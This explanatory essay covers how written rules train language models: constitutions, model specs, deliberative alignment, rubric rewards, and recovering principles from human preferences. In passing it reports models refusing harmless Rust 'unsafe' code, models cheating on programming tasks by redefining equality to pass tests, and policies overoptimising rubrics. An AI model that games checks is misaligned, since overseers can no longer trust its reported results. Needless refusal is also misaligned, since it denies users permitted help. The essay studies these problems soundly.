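A single line in the raters' instructions can determine what a model learns. The 2017 rule to choose the clip in which better things happen is enough for a robot that should move to the right, but it doesn't help a rater when a user asks a language model how to shoplift without getting caught. Suppose one answer gives useful tips and the other declines. A rater following the priorities OpenAI set for InstructGPT's training data should have picked the tips, but the same rater should have picked the refusal under the priorities for the final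 evaluation. More raters wouldn't have settled which label was right, because that depended on OpenAI's instructions.

Developers have since found ways to use written rules in training without passing them through human raters:

| Method | Who applies the text, and when |
|---|---|
| Labelling instructions | People, when they compare answers |
| Constitutional AI | A model, when it criticises, revises and compares answers |
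| Deliberative alignment | The model in training, when it reasons before answering |
| Rubrics | A judge model, when it checks an answer against criteria written for that question |

### Constitutions and model specifications

Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. The "constitution" is a list of principles in ordinary language, some based on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as using the principles twice. First the model criticises its own answers against the principles and rewrites them, and the rewritten answers serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Then the model judges answers by the same principles, and its judgements provide the feedback for reinforcement learning.

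When asked the shoplifting question, the model might first write the tips, then note that they break a principle against helping with crime, and then write a refusal. In the second stage, it would rate a refusal above a list of tips, so no person has to label that pair.

A list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them, though. Suppose answer A is more polite and shorter, answer B is more honest, and the constitution lists politeness, brevity and honesty. If each principle gets one vote, A wins. A judge model that gives honesty the most weight will pick B. The judge model supplies the priorities unless the developer writes them down too.

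Mu and colleagues made this step explicit in 2024 with rule-based rewards. They split a specification into small yes-or-no statements, such as "contains profanity", and wrote separate rules that rank answers by which statements are true of them.

OpenAI's Model Spec is more detailed than the early constitutions, with specific rules and examples of good answers. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in 2026, so outsiders can now compare each company's models with its public document.

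In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model being trained learns to reason through the safety specification before it answers. Zhang and colleagues report that this made models better at withstanding adversarial prompts and reduced unnecessary refusals. Reasoning from a text could plausibly help with both. For instance, several large models refused a harmless request for code that uses "unsafe", an ordinary feature of the Rust programming language. A model that compares the request with the rules might notice that none of them applies. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, as with the models that cheated on programming tasks.

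### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A constitution applies to every question, while a rubric is a checklist for one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions and about as many scientific ones. Another language model wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

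r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

One question in the dataset concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but doctors should give only about 150 at first because correcting too fast is risky. Take two imaginary replies. Reply A calculates the full dose correctly and recommends giving all of it. Reply B recommends 150 and explains why, without any calculation. The weights below are the ones Gunjal and colleagues used in their experiments for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) criteria and for avoiding a pitfall (0.9):

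| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full dose | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the working, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | Partly | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the test result indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No |
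| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. Reply B earns 2.6 of that and scores 0.49. Reply A, which has five times the recommended dose, earns 2.0 and scores 0.38 if the judge is strict about the fourth criterion. If the judge gives credit for the working alone, A earns 2.7 and scores 0.51, which beats B. The rubric also came with its own numerical weights, and with those the strict judge would score the two replies equally.

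A reply that meets all seven criteria still scores 1, so training may well overcome this problem. A developer can also spot the mistake and withhold all reward from replies with an unsafe dose. Being able to spot it is an advantage over using a reward model, where the same mistake would be spread over billions of parameters.

Gunjal and colleagues got better results from a second method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. With this method, developers don't have to tune the weights by hand, but they can't see how the judge combined the criteria.

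To compare sources of reward, the researchers trained models on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a medical test that doctors' rubrics grade, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
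| A model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The best rubric method beat the plain overall mark by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer accounts for nearly 8 of them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a good answer to compare against, and less from turning that answer into a checklist. Rubrics still helped, and even without a reference answer they did about as well as the judge that had one.

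These scores may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini judged answers both during training and in the main evaluation, and a model could have learned to write answers that this particular judge rates highly. Rubric training also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training on overall marks. That gain is smaller but more convincing, because the test's correct answers don't depend on a judge.

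Some parts of the rubrics mattered less than one would expect. Removing the pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer has to foresee how the model will go wrong, just as the designer of a cleaning robot has to foresee that it might knock over a vase. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

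A policy can also learn to satisfy the checklist without doing what the checklist's writer wanted. In the bicarbonate example, reply A could gain another 0.9 by adding a sentence about the risk of correcting too fast, while still recommending the full dose. Training against a rubric can therefore lead to overoptimisation, as can training against any other learned or written score.

### What a program can check

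For some questions, the rubric's only criterion is whether the answer matches a known correct answer, which a program can check without a judge. Rewards based on such checks are already common in mathematics and code. They cost little, don't favour long answers, and don't change when the developer hires different raters.

Many requests are only partly checkable. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good, so "Go." repeated four times would pass.

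Developers can use the checkable part of the request to make preference data without raters. They ask a model for the poem once with the rule about the letter g and once without it, then record the first poem as the preferred answer to the request that includes the rule. A model trained on such pairs learns to follow instructions precisely, but doesn't learn what makes one goldfish poem better than another.

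Even when an answer is either right or wrong, checking it may not be enough. Two students can both get 12, one by valid steps and one by two errors that cancel out, and a reward based only on the final answer would give them the same score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning. It also reports a study in which checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone. But scoring reasoning with a rubric again requires a judge, which can be wrong. Programs that check answers can be fooled too, as when models redefined equality to pass their tests.

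### Recovering rules from preferences

Developers can also go the other way and look for readable rules in comparisons that people have already made. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a compression problem. They look for a short list of principles c that lets a language model M reproduce as many of the original choices as possible:

maximise agreement(original choices, M's choices given c), with at most n principles in c.

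Their program works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, choosing an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
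5. The program drops principles that don't help or rarely apply, and keeps those with the most correct choices minus incorrect ones.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. GPT-4o agreed with the majority about as often with the recovered constitution as without it. This is weak evidence for the constitution, because GPT-4o already shared most of the raters' preferences and could have ignored the text.

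In a second, harder test, the researchers reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of these labels without a constitution, and with 66% on new comparisons when given a constitution recovered from 65 of the reversed ones. The principles therefore carried information about the labels, but GPT-4o still got about a third of the choices wrong when using them, and Findeis and colleagues stress that other lists of principles could explain the same data. *Democratic ICAI* addresses part of this problem by having simulated people debate the reasons for each choice before a model writes the principles. This yields a wider range of possible reasons, but the raters' own reasons remain unknown.

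Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from differences between answers instead of proposed principles. Their program represents each answer as a long list of numbers and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair. A language model names each feature, such as "uses emojis", from pairs where it is strong. A regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. When used to predict which answer people preferred, these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did.

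They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the preferences it found pull in opposite directions:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
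| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a firm opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

When Chatbot Arena users preferred another answer to a refusal, the request was often toxic and the preferred answer often contained unsafe material. A developer who mixes this dataset with HH-RLHF trains a model on contradictory preferences that the developer never wrote down.

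Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the Arena comparisons where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data chose the right answer in 46.2% of safety tests, compared with 8.9% before and 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy on other tests didn't fall. A developer could hardly have made this correction without first putting the preference into words. Reversing the labels also meant overruling the voters, which seems right for toxic requests but would be harder to defend for political opinions, for example.

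The sustainability result shows how a readable rule can mislead. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the raters seem to have disliked irrelevant advice. A general dislike of environmental advice is unlikely, since three quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A developer who copied "avoid mentioning sustainability" into a constitution would make the model worse at answering questions where the environment matters.

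This method also cannot find a preference that people had no chance to express when choosing between answers. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets recorded different kinds of preferences because the answers varied in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted for diverse values and differed more in content.

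### When written principles conflict

Written rules can leave gaps, just as comparisons do. Zhang and colleagues looked for these gaps using requests that set two good principles against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had three language models write a request for each pair. They also made versions in which the user strongly favors one of the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to choose between doing the task as asked and serving the business.

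Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and measured disagreement by the larger one. They counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5 when half the models score 5 and the other half score 2.

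At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of about 300,000 requests, and most of them did on more than 70,000. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to cause conflict, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Differences between companies may also be intended. For example, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's emphasised efficiency.

The better evidence about gaps comes from five OpenAI models, which were all supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Three judge models read the Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied, with "ambiguous" counting as a failure:

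| Verdict on the five answers | Random requests | Requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row suggests that the rules contradict each other, because the models tried different answers and none was acceptable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Providing it breaks the safety rules, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. The first row suggests that the rules are too loosely worded. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun and only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges passed all the responses.

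In most of the requests where the models disagreed, however, at least one answer complied with the Spec and at least one didn't. In the judges' view, then, the Spec did distinguish between those answers, and some models hadn't followed it. The study is good evidence that the Spec has gaps, but much of the disagreement may be due to training that didn't fully work, which rewriting the Spec wouldn't fix.

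The judges' verdicts are uncertain, since any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48% of answers, while o3 found fault with 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. Both readings of "factual" are reasonable, and people would probably disagree about which is right too.

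### Amending the text and changing its reader

Disagreements like this are easier to deal with in a text than in a reward model. The developer can add a line on whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy, with the curriculum as an example, and outsiders can object to it. Members of the public can also help write the rules. Zhang and colleagues cite a project called Collective Constitutional AI, which took input from 1,002 people and found that different groups prioritized conflicting values. Writing the rules together doesn't resolve such conflicts, but it lets people argue about them openly. A developer who averages everyone's comparisons instead overrides some people's preferences without anyone having decided whose to override.

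The weak point of written rules is that a model still has to interpret them. It learned what "harmful" or "factual" means from human writing and labels, including any biases they contain, and another model may have learned different meanings. In the test with reversed labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions that had helped GPT-4o. Claude models did better but also lost some accuracy.

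So a developer who replaces the judge model may change how the rules are applied without editing them. A sensible precaution is to keep a set of difficult cases with verdicts that people agreed on, and to test every new judge on them before using it in training. These verdicts have the usual faults of human labels, but people can discuss a few hundred of them one by one.
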